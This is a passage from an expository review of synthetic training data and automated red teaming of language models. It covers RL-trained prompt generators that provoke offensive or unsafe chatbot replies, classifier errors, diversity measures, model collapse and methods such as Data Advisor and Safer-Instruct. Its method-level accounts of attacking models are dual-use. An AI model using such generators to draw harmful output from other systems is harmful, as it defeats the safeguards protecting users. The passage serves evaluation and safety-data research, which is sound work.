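The 2,598 human-written questions in the table are conversation openers by people whom other researchers had paid to provoke chatbots. Their success rate and diversity are close to those of reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty, but they test for something different from the plain instruction's questions. By the paper's figures, more than four-fifths of the offensive replies to the plain instruction's questions were responses to harmless questions, compared with about a quarter for the human-written questions. A polite user could accidentally set off an offensive reply by asking a harmless question.

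The plain instruction mostly produced questions about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, whereas many in a random sample of the human questions were about politics, immigration or race. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues found most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. This suggests that the generated questions exposed new failures, though some of the difference may be because the people had been talking to other chatbots.

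*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts generally did better on challenges that needed systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better where creative reasoning mattered. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 red teamers, 11 of whom had high expectations of automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues varied the strength of the drift penalty, but no setting gave both high success and high diversity. The penalty only keeps the generator near its starting point and does not reward new prompts. They therefore added a reward for prompts that differ from all earlier ones in wording and meaning. When the target model's task was to continue a text, this method was about as successful as ordinary reinforcement learning and produced clearly more varied prompts. The comparison somewhat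 favours the new method, because the researchers measured diversity in much the same way as they rewarded it.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had a model list many different goals for the tests, then trained a generator to pursue them. The prompts scored well on the usual diversity measures, but on reading them, the researchers noticed that the generator often relied on a few tactics. They added a reward for differing in style from past attempts, and report considerably more diverse prompts than earlier general methods produced.

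Rewarding only success still makes the prompts of newer models less varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three training runs in which the average embedding distance between prompts with the same goal fell by 37–39% as success rose. Longer prompts explain part of the fall. A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), found that prompts also became less varied when the target model never changed. This suggests that the cause is the reward rather than the target model's improving defences, but the study had only one run per condition.

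### Classifier errors

These success rates all depend on a classifier. The one Perez and colleagues used was 84.5% accurate on the human conversations, and errors matter more when real failures are rare. If it had wrongly flagged 2% of the inoffensive replies, it would have produced nearly 10,000 false alarms, more than half of the 18,444 replies it flagged. The researchers advise treating flagged replies as candidates for a further check when a classifier is unreliable.

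The researchers found one systematic error in the classifier. In its training data, the person trying to provoke the chatbot always spoke first, so the classifier learned to associate offence with the first speaker. It initially flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. The researchers corrected this by placing "Hello" before each question, so that the question was no longer the first message.

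Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid them, but some of the published answers are polite, confused refusals. In one, Llama mistakes the user for a language model and explains that the user can't become a doctor. The classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Reinforcement learning can make such errors more common, because the generator gets the same reward when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless reply as when it finds a real failure. Missed failures may be worse, since nobody reviews the harmful replies that the classifier doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones.

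### Subjects that nobody asks about

A biased generator produces more questions about some groups and topics than others. Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to cover the rarer groups and topics, and they recommend examining small clusters of failures as well as large ones. But generating more questions may still miss a subject that almost never appears in the generator's output.

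The instructions people write also affect what a test covers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) made 45 versions of five real instructions and ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. The researchers call the range of risks tested "a design decision".

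*Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from individual clauses of a written policy, so developers can count how many clauses have at least one question. A harm that the policy leaves out still gets no questions.

### NodeSyn

Test questions can also be generated from a detailed list of topics. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to divide a subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics. A second model searches for published documents on those topics and extracts the countries and social groups they mention. A model then combines a topic with these details to write a question. Each question keeps its labels, so the developer can see where failures are concentrated.

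The Google team compared these questions with human-written ones and with questions from an ordinary instruction, using four unnamed mainstream models. The table gives the average failure rate across the four, with the range in brackets:

| Source of questions | Medical advice without a disclaimer (%) | Unsafe answers about self-harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| people | 23.6 (17.5–31.8) | 7.9 (1.9–15.9) |
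| ordinary instruction | 6.5 (5.1–9.0) | 5.1 (2.0–14.0) |
| NodeSyn, two levels of topics | 24.9 (23.0–26.7) | 13.8 (7.5–22.6) |
| NodeSyn, three levels of topics | 29.8 (26.7–32.3) | 16.5 (9.9–25.5) |

The paper's main claim is that model-written questions produced a failure rate up to five times that of human-written ones. That figure comes from one model on self-harm (9.89% against 1.93%). For another model, on medical advice, the rates were nearly equal (32.29% against 31.80%). The method's advantage over an ordinary instruction is more consistent, and the third level of topics increased the failure rate in both subjects.

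A "failure" on medical advice means the model gave no disclaimer, whether or not the advice was sound. Human reviewers found 60 errors in 700 automated ratings (about 9%), which is substantial when some of the measured failure rates are below 10%. Three safety classifiers flagged only 0.6% to 4.2% of the NodeSyn exchanges about self-harm, far fewer than the automated rater did. Rashid and colleagues see this as a serious weakness in the classifiers. The gap may partly reflect different standards, since the rater also counted answers as unsafe if they lacked necessary information about where to get help.

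A high failure rate also doesn't show that real users would ask such questions. Generated prompts can at least look realistic. In a small test for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), seven people could not reliably distinguish prompts rewritten by a model from prompts written by real users.

### From finding failures to repairing them

Perez and colleagues traced some failures to their source. The chatbot repeated a joke about people with dyslexia that appeared 546 times in its training text. Developers could remove the joke before training the next model. They could also change the chatbot's prompt or block certain phrases, though blocking the word "idiot" would not stop insults that use other words. The researchers did not test how well retraining the chatbot on its failures would fix them, and left this to future work.

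Constitutional AI used generated red-teaming prompts as training data, but training on a narrow set of prompts can limit which weaknesses are fixed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained a generator and a target model against each other. The generator settled on a few ways of framing its requests, which may explain why the target model remained weak against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Repeating the original test after training could easily miss this weakness, because the target model may have learned to handle only those questions.

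## What inspection of generated datasets shows

Developers can also examine generated examples directly, which takes far fewer resources than training a model on them, but published work often does little of this. Zhang and colleagues audited the evaluations in eight works on text data and found that none used a dedicated measure of validity, meaning whether the text is well formed. They also judged that none fully measured diversity. The audit can't show how common these gaps are, because they chose the eight works to cover different kinds of method, and some filter web text or correct facts instead of writing training examples.

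### Errors in Self-Instruct's examples

One of the Self-Instruct researchers read 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one instance. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, 58% had a correct and acceptable answer, and 54% met all three criteria. Only 8 of the 116 examples with acceptable answers had a fault elsewhere. Bad answers were the most common fault, which is consistent with the gain that Wang and colleagues got by replacing the answers.

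With a sample of 200, the 54% figure is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Only one person read the sample, so there is no second opinion on what counted as acceptable. Small samples also tend to miss rare faults. If one instruction in 1,000 asked for something dangerous, the full dataset would contain about 52 such instructions, but a sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of containing none.

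### Counting verbs and nouns

To measure variety, Wang and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to extract the main verb and its direct object from each of the 52,445 instructions. For example, "Write a polite email refusing a request" would count as "write email". Only 26,559 instructions had such a pair. Most of the rest were questions or more complex sentences, such as "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not."

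The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of the dataset. That share is low partly because half of the instructions had no verb-object pair to count. Among those with a pair, the share is about 28%. This could still reflect a wide range of requests, but Wang and colleagues gave no comparable figure for human-written instructions.

The count also groups instructions by action rather than subject. A thousand requests for emails about late deliveries and a thousand requests for emails on different subjects would both appear as "write email", while "write letter" and "compose letter" would count as two kinds of task. The count would be nearly useless for a set of prompts asking for home addresses, because almost all of them would appear as "find address", whether the set covered every situation or only requests for a former partner's address.

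Wang and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to compare each generated instruction with the most similar seed. They found that many shared little wording with that seed, though some could still be close in meaning.

Reading the examples in a dataset can reveal problems that these counts miss. In an appendix to *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) describe Alpaca's data as heavily centred on the United States. They also list invented facts, empty answers, instructions that combine two tasks, and requests for images that a text model can't produce.

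### What a judge model's score measures

A dataset of 52,000 examples is too large to read closely in practice, so researchers have judge models score the examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate every example in Alpaca's dataset for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned LLaMA on them with the same settings as Alpaca. GPT-4 rated the new model's answers above Alpaca's on all four sets of test instructions. In a smaller comparison judged by people, the new model won on 63 of 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

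A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than one trained on the selected examples, so the scores were evidently useful. However, the full dataset gave better results than the selected examples on MMLU, a test of knowledge in academic subjects (40.86 against 38.78 for the 7-billion-parameter models).

The filter also made the data less balanced. It removed 88% of the programming examples, leaving 85 of 718, compared with 82% of examples overall. The trained model showed no advantage over Alpaca on several coding skills, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this imbalance. When a judge model scores examples one at a time, its scores don't reflect how many similar examples remain, so filtering for quality can easily reduce coverage.

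Chen and colleagues applied the same threshold to Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by people, and kept 2,996 of them. Filtering by ChatGPT's scores therefore removed about four-fifths of both the human-written and the generated data. Either the two datasets were about equally inaccurate, or the scores reflect something besides accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues got good results without a judge model. They kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers and compared them with the 1,000 that ChatGPT had scored highest. The two sets barely overlapped. Most of the long examples had scored 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold. The table shows how often models trained on each set beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test with 805 instructions. LIMA is a set of 1,000 examples that researchers selected or wrote by hand.

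| Training data | Llama-2-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-2-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of Alpaca | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| 1,000 highest-scoring examples | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| 1,000 longest examples | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 longest, with answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00 | 11.74 | 8.44 |

Choosing examples by length clearly beat choosing them by the judge's score on Mistral-7B, but the two methods were about equal on Llama-2-13B. On Llama-2-7B, the difference was about four instructions out of 805. When Zhao and colleagues started from a better dataset, Evol-Instruct, choosing by score did slightly better than choosing by length on this test (4.32% against 4.09%). Length is a strong baseline but not consistently better than score. Rewriting the answers helped much more than either method of choosing examples.

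A bias toward long answers in the evaluating models can't explain the whole result. When Zhao and colleagues made the competing models write answers of similar length, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. People told to ignore length preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgments. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as Alpaca's longest, yet the model trained on LIMA lost more of the direct comparisons on Llama-2-7B than it won.

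A judge's score is best understood as the judge model's assessment of one answer under one wording of the question. It does not measure how much a target model will learn from the example. "Paris" correctly answers a question about the capital of France, but it teaches a model almost nothing about organising a long reply. A detailed travel plan with one wrong opening time may teach more despite a lower score. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar, and found that models took longer to fit long answers during training.

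Accuracy and length have little to do with safety. An answer that tells a stalker where someone lives could be long, accurate and well written. Zhao and colleagues say they did not examine safety, and Chen and colleagues' main tests measured general helpfulness and ability.

### Whether a flaw harms the trained model

Inspection can't show whether a wrong answer will harm the trained model. GPT-3 improved greatly even though nearly half of its Self-Instruct examples had some fault. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct. Such examples can teach a model to attempt the task and then stop, even if their content is wrong.

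The AlpaGasus experiments give some idea of how much low-scoring data matters. A model trained on the roughly 39,000 examples that met a looser score threshold of 4.0 did better than Alpaca on two test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. About 6,000 of the high-scoring examples were enough to match Alpaca. Many of the other examples evidently added little, and some probably did harm, but they were removed in bulk, so we can't tell which faults were responsible.

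The same kind of error may matter more in safety data. A wrong answer about geography can still help teach the right format if it is correctly formatted. A polite refusal of a harmless question is also correctly formatted, but it teaches the model to refuse such questions.

### Why generated examples repeat

Part of the explanation is that sampling favours likely text. Suppose a generator is writing requests for private addresses and chooses a former partner as the subject with probability 0.6, a celebrity with probability 0.3, and a witness in a trial with probability 0.1. Developers can adjust these odds with a setting called temperature, $T$, which replaces each probability $p_i$ with

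$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Low temperatures make text more predictable and often more accurate, but also make unusual subjects even rarer. Temperatures above 1 do the opposite, and also make nonsense more likely. Even at a temperature of 1, a subject with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 prompts.

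Each call to a generator is also independent of earlier calls, unless the script puts their output into the prompt, so ideas can recur by chance. If each call produced one of 1,000 equally likely ideas, a thousand calls would produce about 632 different ideas, and a second thousand would add only about 233. Repetition sets in sooner when some ideas are more likely than others. Filters like the one in Self-Instruct can remove near-copies afterwards, but they don't guide the generator toward new ideas.

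The generator imitates the examples in its prompt and may copy incidental features, such as their subject, length or tone. Honovich and colleagues saw this when one set of seed examples with few constraints led to a dataset with few constraints. Self-Instruct drew different instructions for each prompt when generating tasks, but it used a fixed set of seed tasks when generating inputs and answers, so the same few examples could influence the style of the whole dataset.

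Some pipelines feed generated examples back into later prompts. In Self-Instruct, two of the eight instructions in each prompt came from earlier output, so a subject that was common early on had more chances to produce further examples. If a tenth of the generated pool concerned email, about 19% of prompts would include at least one generated instruction about email. If the share grew to a fifth, 36% would. The generated instructions may also have increased diversity at first by introducing subjects that the seeds lacked. Wang and colleagues didn't compare this method with using seeds alone, so the net effect is unknown.

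### How preference training affects variety

Preference training can't explain the repetition in the Self-Instruct data, because GPT-3 had none when it generated that data. Most later pipelines use generators that have had such training, and it may make them more repetitive. Preference training rewards a model for answers that people or judge models rate highly, and usually gives no extra reward for a different answer rated nearly as high. If one opening to a story scores slightly higher than another, the model can earn more reward by using it every time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this tendency but doesn't remove it.

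Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF helped models handle inputs unlike their training data but made their output less diverse. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also reports lower diversity after RLHF in most of its tests.

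*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tested whether this narrowing goes beyond wording. It used ten open models, each with 7 billion parameters, to simulate groups of people. In one task, 150 simulated people were each asked twice which colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Two answers from one person should differ less than answers from two people if the group has real differences of outlook, and about as much if everyone has much the same associations. The researchers' measure of this difference was 15.82 for human participants and much lower for every model.

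The other task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. A few models without preference training reached the human level, but most were far below it.

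The ten models formed five pairs, each with one model that had preference training and one that didn't. In the colour task, the preference-trained model was about as diverse as its counterpart or less diverse, except in the Gemma pair when the researchers varied the temperature. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), their later summary, reports that putting unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased diversity more than giving the model a persona or raising the temperature. No method made the models as diverse as people overall.

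These results are only indirect evidence about training data, because choosing colours is very different from writing harmful requests. The pairs also weren't perfectly matched. For example, Google fine-tuned one of the Gemma models and Hugging Face fine-tuned the other, so preference training was probably not the only difference between them.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows one family of models through successive stages of training. The table gives the models' scores on EAD, a length-corrected version of distinct-$n$. Higher scores mean more varied answers to the same prompt.

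| Task | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| CNN/DM (summaries) | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| PRISM (questions about values) | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
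| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Preference training caused most of the loss of diversity on XSum. On CNN/DM, WritingPrompts and PRISM, supervised fine-tuning caused the loss and preference training recovered some of it. Diversity hardly changed on WildBench and rose slightly on Alpaca. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity differently. Preference training can narrow a generator's range, but it isn't always the main cause, and the effect depends on the task. The scores count words, so they don't measure whether the answers differed in meaning.

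### Model collapse

A model can generate a repetitive dataset in a single round, whereas model collapse builds up over repeated rounds of generation and training. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that models can lose the rarer parts of their original data over such rounds.

Suppose a model writes about a rare subject in one text out of 1,000, and it generates 1,000 texts to train the next model. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the subject. Then the next model has no examples of it to learn from and is even less likely to write about it. The subject can disappear permanently, while subjects that happened to appear too often become more common. Larger samples slow this process. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it each time.

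Selection can cause collapse even without such accidents of sampling. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider a model that generates many candidates in each round. A reward function $r$ scores them, and the higher a candidate's score, the more likely it is to enter the next training set. With a large pool of candidates and perfect training, the probability of an output $x$ changes from one round to the next according to

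$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

If two kinds of answer start out equally common and one scores 0.5 higher, the higher-scoring kind will be about 1.6 times as common as the other after one round and 148 times as common after ten. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) had shown that a single reward eventually concentrates the model on the highest-scoring outputs, and researchers had concluded that only fresh real data could prevent this.

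Falahati and colleagues prove that selection with several rewards can also prevent it. With two, the script uses $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right).$$

The model keeps producing both the outputs that $r_1$ favours and those that $r_2$ favours, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$, if four conditions hold. The two groups must not overlap, the starting model must produce some of each, and each reward must score its own group clearly higher than the other. The script must also use both rewards often enough. The more similar the rewards are, the more evenly the script must use them for the proof to apply.

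In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the spread over the classes became less even when one reward was used more often than the other. Class entropy, which is higher for a more even spread, was 1.098 with two equally frequent rewards, 0.791 with a 40:60 split, and 0.036 with a 30:70 split. The last value is about the same as with one reward alone.

In a test closer to alignment training, Falahati and colleagues retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds on its own answers, selected using one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. Alternating between the rewards produced more diverse text, with a distinct-2 score of about 0.60, compared with 0.47–0.49 for either reward alone. It also kept both helpfulness and safety competitive, whereas selecting for only one reduced the other.

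The proof shows that alternating between rewards preserves only outputs that at least one reward scores highly, and that all others disappear over time. For example, answers about witnesses in trials will disappear if neither the helpfulness reward nor the safety reward gives them high scores. The proof also assumes that each new model reproduces the selected distribution exactly, so it doesn't cover rare subjects that are lost by chance because samples are finite.

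Most of the pipelines described earlier train a target model once on a fixed dataset, so they don't run the full loop that leads to collapse. The risk is greater when developers repeatedly train models on their own output and always filter it with the same judge model, which acts as a single reward. Inspecting one generation's dataset might not reveal the problem, because every example could be correct while the range of subjects shrinks slightly with each generation. Developers would be more likely to catch it by comparing every generation's coverage against the same outside list of subjects.

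## Comparisons of ways to make generated data more varied

A generator tends to produce likely subjects, and it does so without a record of earlier calls, so its output repeats some subjects and misses others. Deleting near-copies afterwards shrinks the dataset without filling these gaps. Several methods change the generator's prompt instead. Depending on the method, the prompt names a subject missing from the dataset, sets a random combination of attributes, includes human-written text, or lists earlier output to avoid.

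### Data Advisor

*Data Advisor* (2024), from the University of Southern California and Amazon, adds an advisor model to the Self-Instruct loop. The advisor keeps a running list of the kinds of harm in the dataset. For example, if the seed prompts cover self-harm, violence and illegal activities, and the generator writes a prompt about a privacy violation, the advisor adds that category to the list. A script then prompts the advisor for a missing category, and it outputs cyberbullying. The generator receives this category and a few example prompts and, in the role of a user who wants help with something harmful, writes a prompt about spreading rumours online. The advisor's input grows slowly because it updates the old list with the newest category instead of rereading the whole dataset, and keeps each line to five words.

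The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate 10,000 prompts in about 1,000 rounds, and another 10,000 with Self-Instruct for comparison. Llama 2 Chat wrote a safe answer to every prompt. The researchers mixed each set with about 9,000 general instructions from AlpaGasus and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base models of Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon. They used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the models' answers to harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of safe answers before training and the average gain in percentage points.

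| Test | Harmful questions | Safe before training (%) | Gain with Self-Instruct | Gain with Data Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 550 in 11 categories | 26.4–47.3 | 41.5 | 51.6 |
| BeaverTails | 700 in 14 categories | 50.7–57.0 | 26.7 | 31.3 |

Data Advisor did better than plain Self-Instruct with all three models, and models trained on its data also scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU on average. But Self-Instruct achieved at least four-fifths of Data Advisor's safety gain on each test.

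When trained without the general instructions, Mistral gave safe answers more than 99% of the time, but its MMLU score dropped by 16.9%, to below that of the untrained model. Both safety tests contain only harmful questions, and MMLU is multiple-choice, so none of the three tests measures whether the models trained on the full mixture refuse harmless requests.

### Whether Data Advisor's prompts cover more ground

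The paper measures variety in the text with distinct-n, the share of n-word runs that are distinct. For runs of eight words, Data Advisor's prompts scored 91.8%, higher than the human-curated questions in CatQA. Self-Instruct's prompts never exceeded 42%. At that level, each distinct eight-word run occurs more than twice on average, so the Self-Instruct prompts reused a lot of phrasing.

However, Data Advisor's instructions directly raise this score. The advisor's prompt includes "Avoid using words in the existing ones", and the generator's includes "Avoid using words in the examples". A model can comply just by rewording an earlier request, and distinct-n doesn't distinguish this from a new subject. The paper reports no results without these instructions and no measure based on meaning, so the 91.8% is weak evidence of a wider range of subjects.

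Prompts can also score high for varied eight-word runs while repeating short stock phrases. The paper prints ten generated prompts, from round 28 to round 997. In this small sample, the subjects vary far more than the wording of the requests. Nine prompts contain "can you suggest" or "could you suggest", and the tenth asks for "suggestions". Most also state a harmful aim openly, which a real user with such an aim might avoid.

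Some of the new subjects are useful, such as discrimination by hiring algorithms. Others are obscure, including "spatiotemporal manipulation", "conceptual discombobulation" and "moral dilemma inducing". The prompt for "conceptual discombobulation" is a question about how to challenge the foundations of a philosophical belief and unsettle the people who hold it. A philosophy teacher might ask something similar, so training a model to refuse such questions could make over-refusal worse.

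The researchers also checked the advisor's intermediate steps. It updated the list accurately 84% of the time, and 75% of the gaps it named were new. That share fell from 77% in the first 500 rounds to 71% in the last 500. The shares of new gaps may be too high, because the researchers identified new gaps by comparing key words, so a synonym could count as new. Over 1,000 rounds, 75% would mean about 750 kinds of harm, many of which must be very narrow or overlap.

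The trained models give better support for the claim of wider coverage. Data Advisor matched or beat Self-Instruct in every category of both tests. The largest differences were 24 points for economic harm on CatQA and 28 points for organised crime and terrorism on BeaverTails. Each category has 50 questions, so these are differences of 12 and 14 answers. These are familiar kinds of harm, so the ordinary gaps the advisor found early may have contributed more than the hundreds of unusual ones. A useful baseline would have been a generator that works through a fixed list of well-known harms without an advisor.

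### Listing the attributes to vary

Developers can also decide in advance how the examples should differ. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) does this with AttrPrompt, a method for generating labelled texts to train topic classifiers. The usual prompt might ask ChatGPT for a *New York Times* article on the federal budget. AttrPrompt adds a subtopic, length, style and location, each of which a script picks at random. One prompt might ask for a short piece of investigative journalism about defence spending in North America, and the next for a long opinion piece set in Africa.

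ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their possible values, and people chose the best ones. ChatGPT also checked the subtopics, and the researchers removed any that could fit several topics. For example, the effect of tariffs on manufacturers could fit either "economy" or "international business", so a classifier trained on an article about it might learn the wrong label.

The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on equal amounts of data from each source. The table shows its accuracy on real test examples and the average embedding similarity between texts on the same topic. Lower similarity means the texts are more varied.

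| Dataset | Accuracy: simple prompt (%) | Accuracy: AttrPrompt (%) | Accuracy: real data (%) | Similarity: simple prompt | Similarity: AttrPrompt | Similarity: real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* (26 topics) | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Amazon reviews (23) | 57.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Reddit (45) | 53.5 | 63.3 | 84.2 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
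| StackExchange (50) | 42.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

AttrPrompt improved accuracy by 6 to 10 points, and matched the simple prompt's results at 5% of the ChatGPT cost. Raising the simple prompt's temperature did not help much. Real data was still more varied and trained better classifiers, by a wide margin on three of the four datasets.

Another experiment, by Yu and colleagues, gives unusually direct evidence that variety itself helps. They held one attribute fixed, for instance by setting every article in Asia, and let the others vary. Accuracy fell in most cases. They then combined the best-performing value of each attribute and used that single combination for all the data. The resulting classifier did significantly worse than one trained on data from random combinations. Since each value had performed well individually, the loss probably came from the lack of variety.

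The method can increase one kind of variety while reducing another. For the news articles, similarity within a topic fell, but average similarity across the whole dataset rose from 0.135 to 0.182. Articles on different topics became more alike, perhaps because they drew on the same few styles and locations.

Attributes can also correct a bias that developers know about. By a classifier's estimate, 68% of the news articles generated with the simple prompt were about North America and 0.7% were about Africa. AttrPrompt's articles were spread much more evenly across regions. The real newspaper articles also lean heavily towards North America, so AttrPrompt's articles resemble them less in this respect. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), practitioners most often wanted generated data to be both diverse and similar to real data, but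 these aims can conflict, and developers then have to choose between them.

Yu and colleagues studied only classification, but their idea carries over easily to safety prompts, and Self-Align's topic-guided prompts are a simple version of it. For prompts about home addresses, the attributes could be who is asking, whose address they want, and what excuse they give. Ten values for each attribute, or 30 entries in all, would give 1,000 combinations. A debt collector would appear in about a tenth of the prompts if listed as one of the askers, but might never appear otherwise.

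### Inferring instructions from web pages

Human writing covers many subjects that nobody would think to put on a list of topics. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used web pages as the answers in a training set and had a model write the missing instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given an instruction $x$. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-writing model on $p(x \mid y)$ by reversing 3,200 human-written examples. Given a passage about pruning roses, for example, this model might write "How should I prune my roses?"

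The researchers generated instructions to pair with 502,133 passages from the web. Many pairs were poor because the passage wasn't a good answer to anything or the instruction didn't fit, so they used a model trained on the 3,200 human examples to score each pair from 1 to 5. They then trained a better model on the highest-scoring pairs, used it to rescore them all, and kept 41,821, about 8%.

Training on unfiltered pairs did not improve the model, no matter how many were used, but performance rose steadily with more filtered pairs. Filtered pairs alone were no better than the human-written examples, but combining the two worked much better than using either alone. The web text seems to add variety, while the human examples show how an assistant should answer.

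The final 65-billion-parameter model, Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the seeds, won 71.8%. Some of Humpback's advantage may come from length, because the selected web passages were about 50% longer than the human-written answers and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. However, human judges had roughly the same preferences.

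The evidence on variety is more limited. Li and colleagues counted verb-noun pairs, as in Self-Instruct, and found more of the rarer kinds of task in the web-based data, but only 13% of its instructions contained such a pair. Humpback also did badly on requests for particular formats, such as ASCII art, so some kinds of answer were still missing.

Real text can bring its errors and prejudices into the generated data. The trained model was better than the original at recognising biased statements (60% against 50%), but Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it less likely to write them. The data contained no deliberate safety examples. The model was usually cautious on 30 sensitive prompts, but 30 prompts are too few to show much.

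### Inferring harmful requests from harmful posts

The same reversal solves a practical problem with safety data. Preference training needs harmful requests and bad answers to them, but models with safety training often refuse to write either. *Safer-Instruct* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) used human-written texts as the bad answers, including hate speech, sexual stories, posts about self-harm and tips for illegal activities, mostly from social media. A reversed LLaMA model inferred a request that each text might answer, and GPT-4 discarded every request it classified as safe to answer. About 46% of the 22,217 texts led to a usable example, ranging from 65% for hate speech to 28% for self-harm.

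In the resulting 10,254 examples, the human text is the rejected answer. The preferred answer comes from GPT-4 or, in a second version, is always the same one-sentence apology. One of the researchers read 200 examples and judged 96% of them valid in every part, compared with 54% for Self-Instruct. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researcher counted as valid any request that might draw out a harmful answer.

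The researchers trained Alpaca on 4,500 of the examples and 4,500 ordinary ones. For the ordinary ones, the rejected answers were mostly refusals from the safety data, so the model also learned not to refuse harmless tasks. The table gives the percentage of answers to 300 prompts from each source that GPT-4 judged safe. HH is Anthropic's human-labelled dataset, and Beaver is a version of Alpaca trained on human safety labels.

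| Model | HH prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Safer-Instruct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 |
| Beaver | 96.3 | 87.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpaca trained on HH | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, GPT-4's answers | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, fixed apology | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 100 | 59.7 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that their model is significantly safer than Beaver. But on the two outside tests, Beaver and the versions trained with GPT-4's answers were about equal. Nearly all of the difference in the average comes from the Safer-Instruct prompts, which resemble the new model's training data. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 40% of those prompts, although it had flagged all of them as unsafe to answer. The other tests did not reveal this weakness.

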